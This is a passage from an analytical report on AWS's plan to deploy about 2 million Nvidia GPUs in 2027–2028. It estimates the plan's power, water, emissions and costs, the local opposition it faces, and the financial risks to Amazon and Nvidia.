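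Kress's figure for OpenAI's planned campus is 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 gigawatts, or about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, AWS's 2 million GPUs would need about 5.7 gigawatts, so the true figure may be somewhat below the middle case.

### Electricity over a year

The GPUs won't draw their maximum power all year. If 40% more GPUs can fit within the same supply, average use must be around 70% of the maximum. At that load, the middle case comes to 6.4 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.7, or about 39 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about as much as 3.7 million average American homes use. The low case is 29 TWh and the high case is 52 TWh.

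The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, so the middle case equals 8% of that. But the first full year with all 2 million GPUs running would be 2029, and the IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh by 2030. If use grows at a steady rate until then, it will reach around 870 TWh in 2029, and AWS's additional GPUs will account for 4–5% of the total.

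Newer GPUs use more electricity but do more work per watt. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared early Rubin results with Blackwell Ultra in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. For the same power, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens when each user received up to 100 per second, and about four times as many at 200 per second. The Rubin numbers came from CoreWeave, which tested one pre-production rack with an older model. Even a twofold gain would give AWS a strong reason to choose Rubins if power is scarce. Scarce memory favours older GPUs, so the final mix may depend on which shortage is worse.

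### Whether AWS has enough power

Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in the 12 months to October 2025 and planned to add at least another gigawatt by the end of that year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. Jassy said Amazon's power capacity had doubled since 2022 and would double again by the end of 2027. In July 2026 he said AWS was still on pace to double its 2025 capacity by then (Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*).

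Those statements imply a minimum for the total. If capacity doubled after 2022, half of it was added after that year, and that half includes the 3.8 gigawatts. AWS therefore had at least 7.6 gigawatts in October 2025 and at least 8.6 by the end of the year. The real total is probably much higher, because AWS was also building in 2023 and 2024. If it added 2 gigawatts in each of those years, it would have ended 2025 with about 16.6.

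Doubling therefore means adding between 8.6 and 16.6 gigawatts over 2026 and 2027, or about 4 to 8 a year. In the middle case, the GPUs would need 3.2 gigawatts a year if spread evenly over 2027 and 2028. AWS could supply that, but they would use about 40% to 75% of its new capacity.

Trainium chips need much of the rest. Amazon has promised Anthropic and OpenAI up to 7 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and the million GPUs in the March plan need another 2 to 4. With the August GPUs, the total is 15 to 17 gigawatts, not counting any growth in AWS's ordinary cloud business. Some of this equipment is already running, but AWS will almost certainly have to keep building quickly in 2028, after the period its doubling target covers.

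AWS can't always switch a building from one chip to the other. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (September 2025), Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues identified three AWS campuses in the final stages of construction, with over 1.3 gigawatts for computing, all meant for Anthropic's training. That is enough power to run about 410,000 Rubins in racks. But AWS designed the campuses for air cooling, and Rubin racks use only liquid cooling, so AWS would have to refit the buildings first.

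Jassy expects the capacity shortage to last through 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). He also called the demand AWS already has for 2028 "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. A late data centre would therefore delay revenue, and GPUs waiting in a warehouse would lose value as Nvidia released newer ones.

### What could delay the GPUs

Before connecting a large data centre, a utility studies whether its power plants and lines can carry the extra load, then builds whatever is missing. This can take years and may include a substation or a long-distance line. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA lists slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the main limits on data-centre growth. It also says that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what their grids can support,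 and that companies won't build all of them. AWS's oldest and largest group of data centres is in Northern Virginia.

Large transformers and gas turbines are particularly hard to get quickly. The transformers, which reduce the voltage of long-distance lines to a level a site can use, are mostly built to order. Gas turbines have long waiting lists, so a company that decides in 2026 to build its own gas plant may not have power from it by 2028.

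The amount of power needed for cooling depends on the site. Nvidia designed the Rubin racks to work with water as warm as 45°C, which a site can often cool with outside air alone. Nvidia says a data centre in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year and chillers on the hottest days. On those days, the Arizona site would have less power left for its GPUs, while air conditioners would also be straining the local grid.

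Training causes another problem for the grid. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results, so a cluster's power use can swing sharply. Nvidia says equipment for GB300 racks reduces the swings by limiting how fast power use can rise, storing some energy in the rack, and making GPUs burn power on purpose when their work stops suddenly. The last method wastes electricity but gives the grid time to adjust.

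Rubin Ultra could require changes to the buildings. Nvidia plans for Kyber racks to run on 800-volt direct current, and Lockwood describes a separate cabinet of power equipment and batteries beside each rack. If Kyber slips to 2028, AWS could put its first Rubin Ultras in racks like today's and avoid most of these changes, but it would have to link fewer GPUs in each system.

### Amazon's nuclear, gas and renewable power

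Amazon's largest nuclear contract is with Talen Energy, which owns most of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Amazon first planned to power a data-centre campus next door directly from the plant, bypassing the grid. Two utility companies objected that other customers would have to cover Amazon's share of grid costs, up to $140 million a year by their estimate. In November 2024 federal regulators rejected a request to expand the direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts. Amazon and Talen signed a new contract in June 2025 for up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042, delivered over the grid.

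That would cover 30% of the middle case, but the full amount may not arrive until 2032. The contract also doesn't add any power to the region, because Susquehanna has been running since the 1980s and already supplies other customers. Someone has to build new plants to replace the power Amazon takes.

Amazon has also invested in X-energy, which designs small nuclear reactors, and is supporting a planned nuclear plant called Cascade in Washington state. The first phase would have a capacity of 320 megawatts, which could later expand to 960. The developers expect the plant to start running in the 2030s, too late for the two million GPUs.

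Gas can be quicker. The parent company of the utility NIPSCO announced in November 2025 that it would build two 1,300-megawatt gas plants and 400 megawatts of batteries to serve the 2.4 gigawatts of data centres Amazon plans in northern Indiana. The company plans to bring these online in stages up to 2032, so only some of the capacity is likely to be available in 2027 and 2028.

Amazon has invested far more widely in renewables. AWS (2026) counts over 700 carbon-free energy projects in 28 countries, with more than 40 gigawatts of capacity. Most are wind and solar farms, which on average produce much less than their maximum output. At 30% of maximum, 40 gigawatts would yield about 105 TWh a year, and in the middle case the two million GPUs would use more than a third of that.

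### Emissions

Amazon says it matched all the electricity it used in 2025 with renewable sources, for the third year in a row. This means it bought or supported as much renewable electricity over the year as it consumed, though its data centres may have run on other sources at some hours. For example, a data centre in Indiana can run on gas at night while Amazon counts solar power from another state towards its total.

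How much the GPUs add to emissions depends on which power plants run more to supply them. If gas plants supplied all 39 TWh, they would emit about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at roughly 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. New wind and solar farms offset some of this only if they wouldn't have been built without Amazon's money, and outsiders can rarely tell whether that is true of a particular farm.

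### Water

Amazon's data centres used 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) of water in 2025 (TechRadar, 2026). That is 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with an industry average of 0.84 and 1.15 at Google. The 2 million GPUs would need about 4 billion litres a year at Amazon's rate, which is more than 40% of its 2025 use, or 29 billion at the industry average.

These figures support Amazon's claim to be careful with water, but they are incomplete. The total covers only data centres that Amazon owns and leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Amazon reported the total itself, and even Koomey's review of the 20 largest operators relies on averages that the companies reported.

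A global average is also of little use to a town with dry summers. Amazon cools with air about 90% of the time and uses water only when it has to, which will mostly be in hot weather. That keeps the yearly total low but concentrates demand in the weeks when farms and households also need the most water.

### Electricity bills

Data centres can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. A utility has to pay for its lines and power plants whether or not customers use them fully. If a new data centre uses spare capacity, it shares those costs and everyone else can pay less. If the utility has to build new lines and plants, other customers pay more unless the data centre covers the cost.

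Opponents have strong evidence from PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and customers pay for this through their bills. In 2025 PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including ones not yet built, had added $9.3 billion to these payments for one year.

Some evidence also supports the industry's side. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. In Indiana, NIPSCO expects Amazon's payments to save its other customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

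Both findings can be right. Until 2024 many grids had spare capacity, and growth in demand spread their fixed costs over more sales. By 2025 PJM was running short of capacity, so further growth pushed prices up. Grids will probably have even less spare capacity in 2027 and 2028, so the earlier savings are a poor guide to those years. Contracts like the one in Indiana can protect other customers from the cost of new plants and lines, but they do less to limit wholesale prices, which rise for everyone when power is short.

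### The November 2026 ballot measures

Voters have started to block data centres directly. On 3 November 2026, they sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure on data centres (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict construction in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

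The votes were about data centres in general, and AWS may still be able to build in the next county if a town votes no. But by moving, AWS can lose its place in the queue for a grid connection, and a new site needs its own studies and permits. If AWS lost a site in late 2026, it would be hard to replace in time for the GPUs due in 2027. AWS would have more time to find one for the GPUs due in 2028, though votes in more towns could make that harder.

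## What the GPUs cost and whether Amazon can earn it back

Amazon and Nvidia haven't disclosed a price for the 2 million GPUs. AWS would probably pay Nvidia $150 billion to $225 billion for the GPUs and the equipment that comes with them, based on publicly available figures. With buildings and power equipment, the whole project would cost roughly $250 billion to $380 billion.

AWS could earn that back by keeping the GPUs busy for five years at close to 2026 prices. If newer chips made the GPUs hard to rent after three years, AWS could easily lose money.

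### Price per GPU

SemiAnalysis's estimate of about $53,000 for a GB200, which has an ordinary Blackwell GPU, is a good starting point. Nvidia's sales give almost the same figure. Nvidia reported $62.3 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to January 2026 and shipped roughly 1.2 million GPUs in the last quarter of 2025, which works out to about $52,000 per GPU, including CPUs and networking equipment.

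At $53,000 each, 2 million GPUs would cost $106 billion. That is almost certainly too low, because many of them will be more expensive Rubins. We can estimate a Rubin's price by assuming that Nvidia charges the same per kilowatt as it does for Blackwell, since customers who are short of power care most about their revenue per kilowatt. A Rubin's share of a rack's power is 1.6 times a Blackwell Ultra's, which suggests a price of about $85,000. A four-die Rubin Ultra would cost about $112,000, and a two-die version about the same as a Rubin.

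| Mix of GPUs, as in the power estimate | Cost of Nvidia's equipment |
|---|---|
| Low case: half Blackwell Ultra, half Rubin | $138 billion |
| Middle case | $151 billion |
| High case: mostly Rubin and four-die Rubin Ultra | $180 billion |

Nvidia could charge more than this. A Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell Ultra, so customers might pay well over 1.6 times as much for one. Nvidia is also raising its prices to cover more expensive memory.

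### Cost per gigawatt

Amazon's pledge to the US government was up to $50 billion for nearly 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. In August 2025, Huang told investors that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The table applies these rates to the low, middle and high estimates of the power the 2 million GPUs need.

| Cost per gigawatt | 4.8 GW | 6.4 GW | 8.5 GW |
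|---|---|---|---|
| $38 billion (Amazon's pledge) | $185 billion | $246 billion | $327 billion |
| $50 billion (Huang, low) | $240 billion | $320 billion | $425 billion |
| $60 billion (Huang, high) | $288 billion | $384 billion | $510 billion |

These totals are higher mainly because they include buildings, cooling and power equipment. Huang's figures leave $15 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt for everything Nvidia doesn't sell. Adding that amount for each gigawatt to the $151 billion above gives $247 billion to $311 billion for the middle case, which overlaps with the gigawatt estimates.

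The methods still give different figures for Nvidia's share. At $35 billion per gigawatt, AWS would pay Nvidia $224 billion in the middle case, about 50% more than the price-per-GPU method gives. Part of the gap may come from the power estimate. If a Rubin needs only 2.5 kilowatts, as Nvidia's product page implies, the GPUs need 4.9 gigawatts and Nvidia's share falls to about $170 billion.

Amazon's rate may be lower than Huang's because the government pledge includes Trainium chips, which cost less than half as much as Nvidia's. Huang also had a reason to choose a high number, since he was telling investors how much Nvidia could sell.

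Amazon's current spending provides a rough check on the estimates above, which come to $125,000 to $190,000 per Nvidia GPU. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $75.9 billion on capital projects, according to 鲍. At one accelerator every 14 seconds, it installed about 570,000 that quarter, or one for every $134,000 spent. The many cheaper Trainiums lower that average, while warehouses and data centres that Amazon hasn't filled yet raise it, so the estimates look reasonable.

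### Amazon's capital expenditure

Amazon spent $128 billion on long-lived assets (its capital expenditure) in 2025. The company expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). If the cost of the 2 million GPUs and their buildings were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, it would be $125 billion to $190 billion a year, or 57% to 86% of the expected 2026 total.

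The same budget has to pay for Trainium, the GPUs in the March plan, warehouses, robots and satellites, so Amazon can hardly carry out the August plan without spending more. Jassy told investors in October to expect "meaningfully more" in 2027, as Millward reported, but he gave no figure. He also said Amazon had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters, which covers most or all of the time until the end of 2028.

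Some of the cost won't show up as capital expenditure in those two years, because AWS has already started some of the buildings and leases others for long periods. A bigger budget also doesn't always mean more computing. Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast by $20 billion in July because of higher memory prices, Gerut reported.

### What a Rubin has to earn

Companies spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened this period from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development.

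The example below assumes that a Rubin and its share of the rack cost $100,000, between the $85,000 estimated above and the $125,000 that Huang's figures imply. For the building, it uses $15,000 per kilowatt, the low end of Huang's range. The electricity price is also an assumption.

| Yearly cost of one Rubin | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's equipment | $100,000 over 5 years | $20,000 |
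| Building and power equipment | $54,000 over 20 years | $2,700 |
| Electricity | 22,000 kWh at 8 cents | $1,800 |
| **Total** | | **$24,500** |

A year has 8,760 hours. If customers rent the GPU for 90% of them, AWS has to charge $24,500 ÷ 7,884 = $3.11 an hour to break even. If they rent it for 60%, AWS needs $4.66.

Tying up money also costs AWS something, whether it borrows the money or uses its own. The table therefore includes versions with an 8% yearly return on the cost AWS hasn't yet recovered, which adds about $8,000 a year.

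| | Rented 90% of the time | Rented 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year life, no return | $3.11 | $4.66 |
| 5-year life, 8% return | $4.10 | $6.15 |
| 3-year life, no return | $4.80 | $7.20 |
| 3-year life, 8% return | $5.81 | $8.72 |

These prices leave out staff and repairs, so they are somewhat low. The same method gives $2.04 an hour for a Blackwell Ultra that runs all the time and earns the 8% return, while SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs its owner $2.31.

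### How that compares with rental prices

In January 2026 AWS raised the price of reserving a machine with eight H200 GPUs by about 15%, to $39.80 an hour, or roughly $5 per GPU. A Rubin is rated at nearly nine times the computing speed of an H200, so it should rent for considerably more. Even at $5 an hour, AWS would earn more than the 8% return on a Rubin that stayed busy for five years. At 60% use, AWS would still cover its basic costs but earn less than 8%.

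The largest customers pay much less than the list price. OpenAI agreed to pay AWS $38 billion over seven years for "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs. If that means 300,000 GPUs running for the whole period, OpenAI pays about $2.07 an hour for each, which is close to AWS's estimated cost for a Blackwell Ultra. If it means 200,000, the price is $3.10. In either case, AWS would do better than in the five-year calculation, because the contract gives it two more years to recover the cost.

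Small customers therefore seem to be much more profitable per GPU, but they can leave sooner. A large customer pays less per GPU but takes on most of the risk that the chip will become outdated, as long as it can keep paying.

### Fast growth and negative cash flow

AWS is growing unusually fast for a business of its size. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's revenue rose 39.3% in the third quarter, to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

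If AWS adds about as much revenue in the last quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, it will finish the year with about $176 billion in revenue. Growth of 40% a year would bring that to about $345 billion in 2028, an increase of $169 billion. If all 2 million GPUs were Rubins, they would have to bring in about $65 billion a year to cover their costs and the 8% return. That is less than two-fifths of the increase, so the GPUs could comfortably pay for themselves if Amazon's forecast is right.

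If AWS grew 25% a year, it would add only about $99 billion in revenue by 2028, and the GPUs would need about two-thirds of that. AWS would also be trying to fill the GPUs in the March plan, several gigawatts of Trainium and its ordinary servers, so it could be left with a lot of idle chips.

Amazon is already spending more cash than it brings in. Its operations produced $168.3 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, while it spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment. The difference, its free cash flow, was minus $42.4 billion, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier and minus $7.6 billion in the 12 months to June 2026.

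Amazon's profits look much healthier than its cash flow, because depreciation spreads the cost of each purchase over several years. In the same quarter, Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, and AWS made $17.8 billion in operating income. These results don't yet show whether the investments are good, since negative cash flow is normal for a company that is building quickly and much of the depreciation is still to come. Two million Rubins at $100,000 each would add $40 billion a year in depreciation, more than half of AWS's annual operating income at the current rate.

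Free cash flow probably won't recover soon. If cash from operations grows by 29%, as it did over the past year, it will reach about $217 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. That is less than Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026, and capital expenditure will be higher in 2027. Jassy says that Amazon can afford the spending and that AWS could have a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. If AWS grows by 40% a year for two years, reaching a trillion would then take three more years at 40% or eight more at about 14%.

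Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading when it published these results. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributed the fall both to the company's core business and to worries about cash. The fall is only limited evidence against the spending, because Amazon also missed analysts' forecasts, earning $1.89 a share instead of the expected $1.97. In July, when it raised its spending plan to $220 billion, its shares rose more than 9% after hours. Investors seem willing to accept the spending when the rest of the results are good.

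### Who is behind the backlog

Customers have already signed contracts for some of the demand AWS is building for. Its backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for and AWS hasn't yet earned, was $578 billion at the end of September. That was up $82 billion in three months and equal to about three years of AWS's current revenue.

Much of that money may depend on two companies. OpenAI's two commitments and Anthropic's reported one add up to about $238 billion, or 41% of the backlog if the backlog still includes all three commitments. Amazon doesn't break the backlog down by customer, though Jassy describes it as diverse. Both AI companies need fast growth or new investment to pay for contracts this large. If either ran out of money, AWS might have to renegotiate the contract, even if its wording is firm.

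The 2 million GPUs may be less exposed to this risk than Trainium chips are. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic commitments are largely for Trainium, and AWS could offer unused Nvidia GPUs to any customer with CUDA software. AWS also has other large customers, and signed new agreements with Meta, Salesforce, Oracle and Verizon in the third quarter. But if an AI company failed because demand for AI was weak, other customers would probably be cutting back too, and AWS would have to lower its prices to find new ones.

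### How quickly the chips lose value

Suppose in 2030 a new GPU does three times as much work as a Rubin and rents for $6 an hour. A customer who can use either chip will pay no more than $2 an hour for the Rubin. AWS would still rent it out, because the electricity costs only about 20 cents an hour, but $2 is below the $3.11 AWS needs to recover the purchase price.

Scarce power could end a Rubin's useful life even earlier. At a site with no spare electricity, each old GPU uses power that a new one could use to earn more, so AWS might remove Rubins that still work. A Rubin installed in late 2028 would have to stay in use until late 2033 to reach the five years assumed above, and Nvidia has been releasing a new generation roughly every year.

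So far, older chips have held their value. AWS raised the H200's price more than a year after introducing it, even though faster Blackwell GPUs were already available to rent from AWS. Jassy said in October that short-term rentals of the previous Trainium generation cost more than they had in the first half of the year. The backlog for older Graviton machines had also doubled in a quarter.

All of this happened during a shortage, when customers took whatever GPUs they could get. Jassy expects the shortage to last through 2027, so the GPUs that arrive early should have at least one year of strong demand. Those that arrive in 2028 are riskier. AWS can reduce the risk by signing customers to long contracts before it installs the GPUs, and by moving older GPUs to smaller models or to Bedrock, where customers don't choose the chip.

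### Investing in customers

Amazon and Nvidia both own stakes in companies that buy from them, which can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on AWS. AWS reports $5 billion in revenue even though Amazon has only gotten its own money back. Free cash flow looks better too, because it includes the customer's payments but doesn't subtract the investment.

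In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's net income was $62.6 billion. Its pre-tax income included $53.4 billion from outside its operations, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. The Anthropic gain reflects a higher valuation for the company and didn't bring in cash to pay for GPUs. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon could lose money on both its Anthropic shares and its AWS contracts with the company.

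Nvidia supports its customers on a larger scale and in more ways. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Nvidia (2026) also listed these commitments in its report for that quarter:

- $25 billion for further investments in AI companies, firms that finance data centres and other private companies.
- $36 billion for computing from smaller AI clouds that buy its equipment. Nvidia pays for capacity that the clouds can't rent to anyone else at a better price, and may share in their revenue.
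- Guarantees of up to $105 billion on leases and power for OpenAI's planned 4.25-gigawatt campus. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively.

Nvidia has also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, though the companies still have to sign final agreements.

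Nvidia hasn't announced any such support for AWS's plan, but its support for other companies affects AWS indirectly. Nvidia's money helps AI companies rent computing, some of it from AWS. It also helps smaller clouds buy GPUs and compete with AWS for customers, which could push down rental prices once the shortage ends.

The risk to Nvidia looks manageable. Its guarantees for the OpenAI campus have a cap, take effect in stages and cover 20-year leases. Even the full $105 billion is less than two quarters of Nvidia's current profit. Amazon and Nvidia may be investing in their customers simply because they expect those companies to become more valuable, so the investments don't prove that demand is weak. Amazon's gains on Anthropic suggest that it was right about that company. The arrangement becomes dangerous if customers can't pay without more money from their suppliers, and outsiders can't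 tell how close any of them are to that point.

### Nvidia's results and forecasts

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, up from the $96.2 billion it reported in August and 103% higher than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. Huang had stepped down as chief executive by then, and Kress was running the company on an interim basis, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

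Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the forecast includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Without that week, revenue at the same weekly rate would be about $121 billion, an increase of only 4%.

Nvidia is much more optimistic about the following year. In August it forecast 70% growth, far above the roughly 45% analysts had expected, according to 권 (2026), in *아마존, 엔비디아 GPU 200만개 추가…엔비디아 "내년 더 성장"*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reported that Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75% in November.

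Nvidia is on course for about $424 billion in revenue in fiscal 2027, so growth of 75% would mean about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. To reach that from the adjusted $121 billion, its revenue would have to rise by about 18% every quarter. It grew 18% and 20% in its last two reported quarters, but sustaining that rate for another year would require a huge increase in supply.

AWS's 2 million GPUs would bring Nvidia about $75 billion to $112 billion a year if AWS spread its payments evenly over two years. That is 10% to 15% of Nvidia's forecast revenue for fiscal 2028. While GPUs are scarce, Nvidia could probably sell any that AWS didn't buy to someone else, so a smaller order from AWS would do Nvidia little harm in 2027. It would matter more in 2028 if supply had caught up with demand.

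### Nvidia's reliance on a few buyers

One direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. In July 2026, five direct customers owed 70% of what Nvidia's customers had yet to pay. Nvidia doesn't name these customers, and some may be manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies, so the figures don't show how much AWS buys.

Nvidia's sales by type of customer suggest that it is relying less on the biggest cloud companies. The share of its data-centre revenue from "hyperscale" customers, the largest data-centre operators, fell from 68% in the quarter to January 2026 to 56% in the quarter to October. The rest came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, and those sales nearly tripled in a year. However, Nvidia has promised to rent capacity from some of the smaller clouds. They broaden its customer base, but many are probably less able than Amazon to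 survive a bad year.

Nvidia also gives some financially strong customers that are building large data centres between 90 days and a year to pay. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July, up from $38.5 billion six months earlier. If AWS gets these terms, Nvidia is in effect lending it part of the purchase price for a few months, which helps while Amazon's free cash flow is negative.

Nvidia's advance commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. If several large buyers cut their plans at once, Nvidia could cancel or reschedule some of these commitments, but it might have to pay extra to do so.
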